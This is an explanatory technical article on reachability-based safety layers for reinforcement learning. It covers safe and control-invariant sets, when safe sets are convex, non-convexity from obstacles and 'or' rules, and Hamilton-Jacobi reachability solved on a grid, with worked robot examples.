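# Non-convex safe sets and tractability in reachability-based safe reinforcement learning

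## What a reachability-based safety layer does

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, computes which states a physical system can reach, given how it moves and how hard its motors can push. A reachability-based safety layer sits between the agent and the machine it controls. It uses reachability analysis to check every action the agent proposes against a model of the machine, and changes the actions that would lead to harm. Researchers have built such layers for drones, cars, robot arms and power grids, and many call them safety filters or shields.

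At each time step, the agent observes the state of the system, a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed, and picks an action, such as a steering angle or a motor force. The system then moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions, to raise the expected total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less. Since the agent does not know in advance which actions lead to high reward, it has to try some that look bad. In a tutorial example with a cart that must balance a pole, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method in which the agent, with some probability, ignores its policy and acts at random.

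### Why a penalty for crashing is not enough

Penalising unsafe behaviour does not reliably prevent it. The agent has to crash to learn about the penalty, so crashes still happen early in training. Even after training, an agent that maximises expected reward will risk a crash if the extra reward outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose a crash loses 100 points, and a fast route past an obstacle earns 2 points more than the slow one but ends in a crash once in every hundred runs. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the agent takes the fast route and keeps crashing. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would make it choose the slow route here, but would not guarantee that it avoids crashes in other situations.

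Constrained reinforcement learning instead limits the expected total of safety costs. Schoellig and colleagues point out that this too replaces strict guarantees with guarantees about averages. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) add in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can get the reward function wrong, and that an agent trained on a correct one can still fail in states unlike those it met in training.

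In their experiments, they trained five standard algorithms, ten runs each, to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The agents without a safety layer still broke the safety limits after their performance had levelled off, while the agents with one never did. The reward was based on closeness to the hover point and low control effort, with no separate term for leaving the safe region. The experiments therefore show that learning to do the task well did not make the unprotected agents safe, but they do not test how well a carefully tuned penalty would have worked.

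One advantage of penalties is that they need no model of the system. A safety layer needs a model that covers everything the real machine might do, including bounded errors and disturbances. Without such a model, the layer cannot guarantee safety.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Take a robot driving towards a wall. It can brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Suppose that in its current state only braking at 1 m/s² or harder is safe; these actions form the safe action set. The agent wants to brake at 0.5 m/s². A safety layer can deal with this in three ways:

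- Masking limits the choice beforehand: the agent can only pick a braking rate between 1 and 2 m/s².
- Replacement discards the unsafe action and substitutes a safe one, for example full braking at 2 m/s².
- Projection substitutes the closest safe action, here braking at 1 m/s².

Masking requires a description of the entire safe action set. With continuous actions, this is often hard to obtain because the set tends to have a complicated non-convex shape, as Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) observe in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*. Replacement needs only a single safe action, such as a tested emergency stop, but that action may be so far from the one the agent proposed that the agent makes no progress on its task. Projection avoids this but requires solving an optimisation problem at every time step.

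Kochdumper and colleagues prefer projection for that reason. On the quadrotor benchmark, however, replacement earned the highest average reward, and Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors could leave the projection problem without a solution. They tested only one pendulum and one quadrotor, which is weak evidence for a general ranking.

A safety layer can block actions without slowing learning. In the pole-balancing example, Schoellig and colleagues confined the cart to positions between −1 and 2.4 and trained one agent with a safety layer and one without. The agent with the layer stayed within the limits and reached high rewards after fewer interactions, presumably because it spent less time in useless states. The quadrotor and pendulum agents with the layer learned about as fast as those without it, or faster.

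### Safe now and safe from now on

Everything so far assumes that the layer can distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Checking whether the robot is touching the wall is not enough. The constraint set contains all states that currently break no rule. For this robot, those are the states in which it is not inside the wall, whatever its speed. All other states are failure states.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the example of a robot approaching a wall. At speed v and with a maximum braking rate of u, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2u) to stop, which is 4 metres at 4 m/s and 2 m/s². If it is 5 metres away, it can stop in time. If it is 3 metres away, no command can prevent a collision, and even with full braking it hits the wall at 2 m/s. The state at 3 metres is therefore unsafe, even though it belongs to the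 constraint set because the robot has not yet violated a constraint.

A safe set excludes such states because it contains only states from which some control can keep the system in the constraint set indefinitely. The largest safe set is called the maximal safe set. In the example, this set consists of all states in which the robot is at least its braking distance from the wall, standing still, or moving away from the wall.

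A safety layer must also ensure that it never runs out of safe actions. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some control can keep the system inside forever. The maximal safe set for the wall is control invariant because, under full braking, the required stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall. If the system starts in a control invariant set that lies within the constraint set, and the layer accepts only actions that keep it there, a safe action exists at every step because every state in the set has one. A set is robustly control invariant if control can keep the system inside it under every disturbance the model allows.

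A safety layer cannot enforce every subset of the maximal safe set. For example, take the set of all states in which the robot is between 5 and 6 metres from the wall and approaches it at no more than 1 m/s. All of these states are safe, but a robot at exactly 5 metres that is still rolling forward leaves the set immediately, whatever action it takes. A layer required to keep the robot inside the set would therefore have no action to approve.

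### Looking forward and looking back

To check an action, the layer can compute the forward reachable set, which contains all states the system can be in later, given where it starts, what inputs it receives and which disturbances may act on it. Suppose the floor may slope slightly, changing the robot's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. The robot can then count on only 1.8 m/s² of braking, so it needs about 4.44 metres to stop from 4 m/s. It is moving at that speed 6.5 metres from the wall, and the agent proposes to coast for half a second.

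On a level floor, the robot would end up 4.5 metres from the wall, still moving at 4 m/s, and could stop in time. On the steepest allowed downhill slope, it would end up 4.48 metres away at 4.1 m/s and need 4.67 metres to stop. The forward reachable set therefore extends outside the safe set, and the layer has to reject the action. A layer that predicted only the level-floor motion would have approved it.

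The backward reachable set contains the states from which the system can end up in a given target. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two cases in its definition. If the target is a goal, the set contains the states from which some control reaches it. If the target consists of the failure states, the set that matters for safety contains the states from which failure is unavoidable under any control, and every state outside it is safe. For the robot on a level floor, the unsafe states are the wall itself and those in which the robot is closer to the wall than its braking distance.

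### Which way to be wrong

Outside textbook examples, nobody can compute these sets exactly, so the layer uses simpler sets to approximate them. An inner approximation is contained in the true set, and an outer approximation contains it. The set being approximated determines which kind a designer may use.

The computed safe set must be an inner approximation of the true one. On the level floor described earlier, the robot can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s. If the designer cautiously assumes 1 m/s², the layer requires 8 metres. The robot then drives more slowly than it has to, but it never hits anything. If the designer assumes 4 m/s² instead, the layer requires only 2 metres, so it accepts a state 3 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, and the robot hits the wall.

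Overestimating the forward reachable set is safer than underestimating it, whereas the opposite is true of the safe set. If the computed forward set is too large, the layer may predict a collision that could never happen and reject a harmless action. If it is too small, the layer may miss a collision that could happen. A designer also has to overestimate the backward reachable set of the failure states rather than underestimate it, because its complement is the safe set.

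In both cases the layer may reject a safe action but never allows an unsafe one. A method's conservativeness is the amount of safe behaviour it forbids. Conservativeness is easy to overlook because it does not weaken the guarantee, but it can make the system useless. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that is only ever allowed to stand at the side of the road. Derajić describes a version of this in dense crowds, known as the freezing robot problem, in which a planner that prepares for the worst case from every pedestrian finds no permitted way forward.

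*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) reports tests of driving agents on recorded traffic at urban intersections. Checking the lane-changing and lane-following actions made the agents reach their goals more often, but adding a check for crossing the intersection made them reach their goals significantly less often. The cause was the safety rule, which ignored right of way, and not the geometry of any set. An overly simple geometry can also make agents reach their goals less often, even when the rule is right.

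### Two families of methods

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability starts from the failure states and works backwards in time. It solves a partial differential equation to assign each state the worst constraint violation that will occur under the best control, and a state is safe when this value is at most 0. Standard solvers store the values on a grid that covers the whole state space, so the safe set can have any shape, including holes and separate pieces, down to the resolution of the grid. Looking up the values while the system runs takes little computation, but calculating them takes a lot because the number of grid points multiplies with every state variable. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put it at four. Each solution also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles, which is awkward for a robot that discovers its surroundings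 as it moves.

Set-based reachability needs no grid. It describes a set explicitly, such as by a short list of vectors, and passes the set through the system's dynamics one time step after another. For most types of set, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. This efficiency comes from the choice of shape. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) uses zonotopes and constrained zonotopes, two families of convex shapes with flat sides, because a computer can add such sets together and test them for collisions efficiently. Set-based methods can also supply control invariant sets, at least for systems with linear dynamics, and *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds its safety layer directly on such sets. Krasowski and colleagues note that, unlike HJ reachability, set-based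 methods cannot handle arbitrary non-convex sets. Some of the shapes they use can be non-convex, such as the polynomial zonotopes that Kochdumper and colleagues use, but each type can represent only a limited range of sets.

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The safe set of the robot and the wall is convex. Suppose instead that a point robot moves through a corridor 10 metres wide with a pillar 2 metres wide in the middle. Level with the pillar, there are 4 metres of free floor on each side, and the segment from one side to the other runs through the pillar. A convex set that contains both sides therefore contains the pillar too, so it is useless as a safe set. A convex set that avoids the pillar covers at most one side, and a safety layer built on it forbids half of the free width, although the robot could pass there safely. HJ reachability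 would keep both sides, provided the robot has few enough state variables for the grid. When no computationally tractable method can describe the shape of the safe set, how much safe behaviour is lost, and what does it take to recover it?

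## Finding out whether the safe set is convex

A designer who knows that the safe set is convex can approximate it closely with polytopes, without a grid or a more complicated family of sets. The designer can often tell whether the set is convex from the equations of motion, the available commands and the safety rules, before computing it.

### When the safe set must be convex

A system is linear if each entry of its next state x⁺ is a weighted sum of the entries of the current state x, the control input u and the disturbance d. In matrix form, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ed. The state must stay in the constraint set X, the controller may pick any input from a set U, and the disturbance may take any value in a set D.

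If a linear system starts halfway between two states and receives the average of their two inputs, it ends up halfway between the two next states, provided the disturbance is the same. The same holds for any weighted average, and the convexity proof uses little else.

For a target set S, the one-step predecessor set Pre(S) contains the states in X from which some input in U brings the next state into S, whatever the disturbance. If X, U and S are convex, so is Pre(S):

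1. Take two states x₁ and x₂ in Pre(S), with inputs u₁ and u₂ that bring them into S. Pick any point x = λx₁ + (1−λ)x₂ on the segment between them, with λ between 0 and 1, and mix the inputs in the same ratio: u = λu₁ + (1−λ)u₂.
2. Since X and U are convex, x lies in X and u lies in U.
3. For every disturbance d, the next state is λ(Ax₁ + Bu₁ + Ed) + (1−λ)(Ax₂ + Bu₂ + Ed). Both bracketed states lie in S, and S is convex, so the next state lies in S as well. Hence x belongs to Pre(S).

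Let S₀ = X and apply the operation repeatedly. S₁ = Pre(S₀) contains the states from which the system can obey the constraints for one more step, S₂ = Pre(S₁) contains those from which it can do so for two more, and so on. If X and U are closed and bounded, the maximal safe set is the intersection of all these sets. Any segment between two points of the intersection lies in every set, so the intersection is convex too.

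Liu and Ozay (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*, prove the one-step result in this way. They also assume that D is convex, but the proof never uses this, so the result still holds for a disturbance with only two possible values, such as a fan that is either on or off. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, give a shorter proof for systems without a control input. They add all the segments between points of the maximal set and show that the system still cannot leave the enlarged set. Since the maximal set contains every such set, it must already have included those segments. Their proof also covers a matrix A that varies unpredictably within known bounds, and it extends to systems with control if U is convex.

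The iteration can be illustrated with a one-dimensional system of a kind that Liu and Ozay use, x⁺ = 2x + u + d, with |x| ≤ 4, |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.2. When |x| ≥ 0.5, the best input and the worst disturbance together turn |x| into 2|x| − 0.8. The sets S₀ to S₄ are the intervals [−r, r] with r = 4, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, and they shrink towards the maximal safe set, [−0.8, 0.8]. All of them are convex, but stopping at S₄ gives an outer approximation that includes unsafe states such as x = 0.95, from which the disturbance can force the system past 4 on the fifth step. Liu and Ozay therefore prefer to start from a small robustly control invariant set and enlarge it. In this example, [−0.4, 0.4] grows to intervals with r = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and the layer can safely use any of these.

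The argument is the same in continuous time, except that one mixes entire trajectories instead of single steps. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) calls the safe set the "viability kernel" when there are no disturbances and the "discriminating kernel" when there are.

A test system from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) meets all the conditions. It is a mass on a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, whose position and speed must both stay between −5 and 5. At speed v the mass needs a distance of v² to stop, so it must be at least that far from the position limit it is moving toward. The states that satisfy this form a convex set with an area of about 42, out of 100 for the whole box. The other 58 are excluded because they are unsafe, not because the set must be convex, and a convex polygon with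 enough sides can cover nearly all of the 42.

### An obstacle in the middle

In that system the forbidden positions lie outside the permitted range. An obstacle puts forbidden positions between permitted ones, so the constraint set is no longer convex. For example, suppose a robot on a line can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², and an obstacle occupies all positions |x| ≤ 5 m. We measure areas only over the states with |x| ≤ 50 m and |v| ≤ 6 m/s, but the robot is free to leave this window.

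The window has an area of 100 × 12 = 1,200, in units of metres times metres per second. The obstacle takes 10 × 12 = 120 of it. A robot to the left of the obstacle that moves right at speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is 18 metres at 6 m/s. The states in which it is too close to stop have an area of

∫₀⁶ v²/2 dv = 36,

and the mirror-image states on the right have the same area. Together, 72 units satisfy every constraint now but lead to a certain collision.

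This leaves a maximal safe set with an area of 1,008, split into two pieces of 504 each. (Counting contact with the obstacle as a collision doesn't change these areas, because boundaries have no area.) The right-hand piece consists of the states with x > 5 if the robot stands still or moves right, and x > 5 + v²/2 if it moves left. Its convexity follows from the proof, because the region to the right of the obstacle is a convex constraint set on its own and the dynamics are linear. The two pieces together are not convex, because the robot is safe standing still at −20 m or at 20 m but is inside the obstacle halfway between these two states.

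A convex safe set can cover at most one of the pieces. This doesn't matter for a robot that always starts on the right, since it can never get past the obstacle. In a plane, the robot can get around it, and the pieces are harder to separate. Let the obstacle be a square pillar, |x| ≤ 5 and |y| ≤ 5, and let the robot accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis. The robot is at x = −15, y = 4 and moves towards the pillar at 6 m/s. It is 10 metres from the pillar and needs 18 to stop, but it can swerve. Moving 1 metre sideways takes about 1.4 seconds, and the robot travels only 8.5 metres forward in that time, so it passes the corner.

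The free floor around the pillar is the union of four convex regions: left of it, right of it, above it and below it. A designer might compute a convex safe set for each region and join the four. The result would be safe to use but would not contain the state just described, because the robot cannot stay in the left region and has not yet reached the upper one. Computing a safe set region by region therefore loses all manoeuvres that cross from one region into another.

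Computing the unsafe states obstacle by obstacle makes the opposite and more dangerous error of treating some unsafe states as safe. If we add a long wall that fills everything above y = 5, the robot could avoid the wall alone by driving straight on, and the pillar alone by swerving upwards, but it cannot avoid both. Full braking delays the impact only to 2 seconds. In that time the robot can move 2 metres sideways, but it would need to move 9 to get below the pillar. In robotics, a state from which every possible future trajectory ends in a collision is called an inevitable collision state, a term introduced in *Inevitable collision states*. In *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011) give this interaction between obstacles as one reason finding these states takes so much computation, because the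 usual methods have to start from scratch when a new object enters the scene.

### Rules that contain "or"

Being outside the pillar means being left of it, right of it, above it or below it. Rules joined by "and" give intersections, which preserve convexity, but rules joined by "or" give unions, which usually do not. An "or" can make the safe set non-convex even without an obstacle. Suppose a delivery robot must either stay at least 10 metres from people or drive at no more than 3 m/s. It may drive at 2 m/s at a distance of 4 metres, and at 6 m/s at a distance of 12 metres. The midpoint of these two states, 4 m/s at 8 metres, breaks the rule, so the safe set is not convex.

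Path planners have long had to deal with non-convex safe sets. *Convex Model Predictive Control for Vehicular Systems* (2014) treats passing an obstacle on the left or the right as a discrete decision and encodes it with binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. *Computational Tradeoff in Minimum Obstacle Displacement Planning for Robot Navigation* (2023) does the same for a robot with linear dynamics, where collision avoidance is the only non-convex constraint. Each obstacle gets four binary variables at every time step, one per side. Setting a variable to 1 lifts the requirement that the robot be on that side of the obstacle, and at most three of the four requirements may be lifted at once.

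With 5 obstacles and 20 time steps, this makes 400 binary variables. Such problems are NP-hard, as *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) notes, so no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. Non-convex obstacles add more binary variables. The car planner in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), for example, splits them into several convex obstacles.

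The set of available commands can also make the safe set non-convex. Many reinforcement learning agents choose from a short list of actions, which is not a convex input set. Take x⁺ = 3x + u with |x| ≤ 1. Every state in this interval is safe if u can take any value between −2 and 2. If u can only be −2 or 2, the middle third of the interval is unsafe because either command moves the state outside the interval. Requiring safety for a second step removes the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. The maximal safe set is a Cantor set, which has a total length of zero. Real machines will rarely have a safe set this irregular, but the example shows that linear dynamics and a convex constraint set do not guarantee a convex safe set.

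### Dynamics and bodies that turn

In a nonlinear system, averaging two sequences of commands does not necessarily average their results. Suppose a car drives at a constant 5 m/s and can turn by at most 45 degrees per second. After 2 seconds of full left steering, it is 6.4 metres ahead of its starting point and 6.4 metres to the left. Full right steering gives the mirror image. The point halfway between these two positions is 6.4 metres straight ahead of the start. The car cannot be there after 2 seconds, because it has driven 10 metres, and any path of that length within its turning limit ends at least 9 metres from the start. The forward reachable set is therefore not convex.

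*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) analyses a car of this type over 2 seconds. Ordinary zonotopes enclosed the curved set in a much larger convex one, whereas polynomial zonotopes followed the curve closely. If a method adds such an excess at every time step, the errors can accumulate. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) call this the wrapping effect in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*.

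The safe set can also be non-convex, even when the constraint set is convex. For example, the same car might be 3 metres from a long straight wall, unable to stop, with a turning radius of 6.4 metres. Driving parallel to the wall is safe in either direction, at a heading of 0 or 180 degrees. At 90 degrees, halfway between the two, the car faces the wall and cannot turn away in time.

Nonlinear equations do not always have this effect. In *Convexity of reachable sets of nonlinear ordinary differential equations*, Reißig (2007) proved that the forward reachable set remains convex if the system starts in a small enough ball of states, and gave a bound on the radius that can be computed from the equations. This helps a safety layer that knows the current state up to a small measurement error and checks one fixed plan. The theorem does not cover the spread of states caused by a free choice of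 steering, which bends the set in the car example.

The vehicle's shape can also make the safe set non-convex. If a vehicle is modelled as a thin rod 4 metres long, its centre can be right at a wall when the rod is parallel to it, but must be at least 2 metres away when the rod is perpendicular. Halfway between these two placements, the rod is at 45 degrees with its centre 1 metre from the wall. One end is then inside the wall, because this angle requires 1.41 metres. *Growing Convex Collision-Free Regions in Configuration Space using Nonlinear Programming* (2023) describes the same problem for robots with joints, where an obstacle that is convex in ordinary space can become non-convex when the coordinates are the robot's joint angles.

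A circle looks the same from every direction, so designers often draw circles around the vehicle and enlarge the obstacles by the circles' radius. Then only the positions of the circles' centres matter. A single circle around a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide has a diameter of 4.9 metres, so the planner treats the car as more than twice as wide as it is. Several smaller circles fit better but require more checks.

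None of these features proves that the safe set is non-convex. The designer can prove it by finding two safe states with an unsafe state on the segment between them, as in the examples above. Failing to find such states, however many segments are tested, does not prove that the set is convex.

### Two ways to state the safety check

The safety layer described so far checks whether the next state lies in a known, robustly control invariant safe set. The shape used to represent that set limits how permissive the layer can be.

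Alternatively, the layer can compute the forward reachable set of a planned movement and check that it misses every obstacle. This check may cover only a few seconds, so the plan has to end in a state that is known to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* assumes that the robot can brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps and then remain stopped. Every approved plan ends with this failsafe manoeuvre, which the robot carries out if the layer cannot repair the agent's next plan. In the paper, the obstacles stand still and the robot senses all of them at once. If the obstacles could move, a stopped robot would not necessarily be safe.

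Suppose again that the robot on the line is at x = −20 m, moving right at 4 m/s, and that the agent proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² for one second. The robot would then be at −15.5 m with a speed of 5 m/s, and full braking would stop it at −3 m, inside the obstacle, so the layer rejects the plan. If the robot coasts for that second instead, it can stop at −8 m, short of the obstacle. The highest acceleration the layer allows for that second is about 0.62 m/s². A layer that used the exact safe set would impose the same limit, because on a line nothing avoids a collision better than full braking. In the plane, the two checks can differ. If braking is the only failsafe manoeuvre, the layer rejects any plan that leads to the state from which the robot could still swerve past the pillar.

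The forward check does not use the shape of the free space, which may have any number of holes. It compares one small set with one obstacle at a time, and if both are convex, each comparison is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With 20 time steps and 5 obstacles there are 100 comparisons, and a sixth obstacle adds 20 more.

Finding a plan that passes is still difficult. Kochdumper and colleagues compute the reachable set for all available actions at once and keep track of which action leads where. An action is certain to miss an obstacle with flat faces only if its part of the reachable set lies entirely beyond at least one face. Each face therefore yields its own set of safe actions, and the union of these sets is usually not convex. A robot in front of the pillar, for example, may steer left or right but not go straight ahead. With three obstacles of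 four faces each, choosing an action may require considering 4³ = 64 combinations of faces.

Krasowski and colleagues state that set-based methods cannot handle arbitrary non-convex sets. This statement needs a qualification, because a set-based layer can let the robot pass a pillar on either side without representing the free space.

For linear systems, set-based methods can compute non-convex safe sets directly. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (Wang, Jungers and Ong, 2019) still called the exact computation an unsolved problem for general non-convex constraints, but *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) gives an approximation method for constraint sets of any shape, as long as they are closed and bounded. The difficulty is that the number of pieces can multiply at every step. Without disturbances, the predecessor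 set of a union is the union of the predecessor sets, and each of these has to be intersected with every convex piece of the constraint set. With the four regions around one pillar, ten steps can produce up to 4¹¹ pieces, or about 4.2 million. Many of them will be empty or covered by others, but the program has to check which ones.

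## Computing the whole safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Describing a safe set piece by piece becomes impractical when there are many pieces. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability instead gives every state a value whose sign shows whether the state is safe.

### Describing a set by the sign of a function

A set is closed if it includes its own boundary. The distance from a point to a closed set is 0 if the point is in the set and positive otherwise, so the set consists of exactly the points where its distance function is at most 0, called the function's zero sublevel set. This holds for every closed set, so holes and separate pieces need no special treatment. HJ methods usually work with the signed distance to the boundary, which is negative inside the set.

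In the earlier example, a robot moves on a line with an obstacle at |x| ≤ 5 m. If the robot may touch the obstacle's edges but not enter it, the single formula h(x) = 5 − |x| gives the signed distance to the constraint set on both sides of the obstacle and inside it. The distance is −15 at both −20 m and 20 m, and 5 at their midpoint, x = 0, which is inside the obstacle.

Munhoz Arfvidsson, Hadjiloizou and colleagues (2025) point out in *pyspect*, a paper about a software toolbox for reachability, that set operations become simple arithmetic. The minimum of two sets' functions represents their union, and the maximum represents their intersection. Changing the sign of a set's function gives the set's complement, including the boundary between them. The delivery robot that must stay 10 metres from people or drive at no more than 3 m/s has the constraint function min(10 − distance, speed − 3).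 This is −1 at 4 metres and 2 m/s, and −2 at 12 metres and 6 m/s, so both states obey the rule. At their midpoint, 8 metres and 4 m/s, it is 1, so the rule is broken.

A designer has to combine the constraints before computing the safe set. Combining safe sets computed separately can wrongly mark a state as safe. In the example of the robot that could avoid either the pillar or the long wall but not both, each separate result is at most 0, so their maximum is too.

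### Safety as a game

The constraint function h describes only the present. To cover the future, HJ reachability looks at the largest value that h takes along a whole trajectory, which is the worst violation that ever occurs. The control should make this value as small as possible. Since nobody knows the disturbance in advance, the method assumes the one that makes it as large as possible. This turns safety into a game between two players:

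V(x) = sup_β inf_u sup_{t ≥ 0} h(x(t)).

Here "sup" and "inf" are the mathematical versions of "largest" and "smallest", u is the control over time, and β is a rule that sets the disturbance at each moment and may depend on the controls up to then, but not on later ones. This gives the disturbance a small advantage. Real wind does not respond to a controller, but Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the worst possible wind might happen to match such a response, so the guarantee has to cover it.

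For the robot on the line, we can write V down. Suppose it is to the left of the obstacle, moves right at speed v and can brake at 1 m/s². Full braking stops it at x + v²/2. As long as this point is not past the middle of the obstacle,

V = 5 + x + v²/2.

At x = −20 m and 4 m/s, V is −7, and the robot can stop 7 metres short of the obstacle. At 6 m/s, V is 3, and even with full braking the robot ends up 3 metres inside it.

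If the floor may slope as before, changing the acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s², the robot is guaranteed only 0.8 m/s² of braking, and V becomes 5 + x + v²/1.6. At −20 m and 5 m/s, V rises from −2.5 to about 0.6, so the state is no longer safe.

### The equation that V solves

Few systems allow such a formula, so a computer has to find V by solving an equation. Let V(x, t) be the worst violation between time t and a final time T, and let f(x, u, d) be the rate at which the state changes under control u and disturbance d. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give the equation, called the HJ variational inequality, in this form:

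max{ h(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + min_u max_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = h(x).

Its parts have the following meanings:

- The term h − V compares the present violation with the worst one from now on. It is never positive, because "from now on" includes the present.
- The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable. Its product with f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and "min max" selects the best control against the worst disturbance.
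- The derivative ∂V/∂t accounts for the time left. If the horizon is long enough for V to settle, this term disappears.
- The outer maximum is 0, so at least one of the two terms is 0 in every state. If the first is 0, the worst moment is now. If the second is 0, V stays constant under the best control and the worst disturbance.
- At the final time no future remains, so V equals h.

The formula for the robot on the level floor passes this test. When the robot moves right, the derivatives of V with respect to position and speed are 1 and v. The rate of change is therefore v + vu, which is smallest under full braking, u = −1, where it is 0. The first term is −v²/2, which is negative, so the maximum is 0 as required. If the robot is to the left of the obstacle and moves away from it, the worst moment is now, so V equals h and the first term is 0.

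V does not have a gradient everywhere. For example, it can have a kink in front of a pillar, where swerving left and swerving right may be equally good. Mathematicians therefore use the viscosity solution, a generalised kind of solution that exists despite the kinks. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, cite the result that V is the only viscosity solution. They require the constraint set to be closed, but it need not be convex, connected or bounded.

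By convention, states with V ≤ 0 count as safe, but with a disturbance, a state where V is exactly 0 can be unsafe. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller must bring a point to an exact spot at a fixed time while a disturbance of equal strength pushes it sideways. The controller can bring the point arbitrarily close to the spot, so the value is 0, but some disturbance always makes it miss.

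In the corrected theorem by Hirsch and colleagues, the obstacle includes its edge, and only states with V < 0 are safe. The theorem also requires that, for each state and control, the velocities the disturbance can cause form a convex set. Without this condition, some states with V = 0 are safe and others are not. Hirsch and colleagues do not consider any of this an immediate concern for practitioners. A safety layer that requires V to be slightly below 0 avoids the problem.

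### Solving the equation on a grid

Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describes a method that replaces continuous time with short steps of length Δt:

1. Lay a grid over the relevant part of the state space, and set V₀ = h at every grid point.
2. At each grid point x, calculate where the system would be after one time step, x + Δt · f(x, u, d), for every control and disturbance. This point usually falls between grid points, so estimate its value by interpolating between the neighbours.
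3. For each control, find the largest estimate over all disturbances. Then choose the control for which this is smallest.
4. Compare the result with h(x) and keep the larger number as the new value at x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values stop changing.

The update is V_{k+1}(x) = max{h(x), min_u max_d V_k(x + Δt · f(x, u, d))}. Other programs, including the Level Set Toolbox that Fisac and colleagues used, replace the derivatives in the HJ equation with differences between neighbouring grid values.

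After k rounds, V_k covers only the next k time steps. Stopping early can therefore leave unsafe states in the computed set, as with the shrinking intervals in the earlier one-dimensional example. Once the values stop changing, the layer can store them in a table.

### Letting the agent act freely inside the set

V supplies both a test for safety and a safe action. Researchers call the resulting safety layer "least restrictive". Where V is negative, the agent may take any action. At the boundary, where V reaches 0, the layer replaces the agent's action with the control that minimises max_d ∇V · f. This control lowers V fastest against the worst disturbance.

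Suppose the robot on the level floor is at −20 m, moving right at 4 m/s, and the agent accelerates at 1 m/s². V starts at −7 and reaches 0 after about 0.8 seconds. The layer then brakes fully, and the robot stops at the edge of the obstacle. This works only if the layer checks V continuously. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it measures V = −0.91 after 0.7 seconds and lets the agent continue. At the next check, V is already 0.04, and the robot will end up 4 centimetres inside the obstacle. A real layer therefore has to either check where the next action leads or take over earlier, with a margin of about 1 metre in this example.

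A designer can add such a margin without recomputing V. Fisac and colleagues prove that for every c ≥ 0, the states with V ≤ −c form a robustly control invariant set. To keep the robot at least 2 metres from the obstacle, the designer can use the set V ≤ −2.

Early experiments tested the method on small systems. Fisac and colleagues let a quadrotor learn to follow a changing target height between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The model had two state variables, height and vertical speed, and allowed for unknown accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s². The learned controller's weights all started at 0, so it first let the quadrotor fall. The layer commanded full thrust near the floor. After about a minute, the quadrotor roughly followed the target, and it never crashed.

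The layer slowed learning at first, because the learning algorithm gained little information while the safe control acted. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) had reduced this problem by adding a penalty that grows as V approaches its value at the boundary. In a cart-pole simulation, the agent learned faster with the penalty, and the layer intervened less often.

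Akametalu and colleagues also tested a quadrotor with a deliberately wrong model, which assumed disturbances ten times smaller than in the previous test. With the standard safety layer, the quadrotor left the computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice. A modified layer compared the measured disturbance with the assumed bound. When it detected the mismatch, it moved the quadrotor to states with lower V, and the quadrotor did not crash. The shape of the safe set did not contribute to the two crashes, and solving the HJ equation exactly would not have prevented them.

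### What the grid costs

With 91 grid points per state variable, the number of values grows as follows:

| State variables | Grid values | Memory at 4 bytes per value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,281 | 33 kilobytes |
| 3 | 753,571 | 3 megabytes |
| 4 | 6.9 × 10⁷ | 274 megabytes |
| 5 | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 25 gigabytes |
| 6 | 5.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 terabytes |

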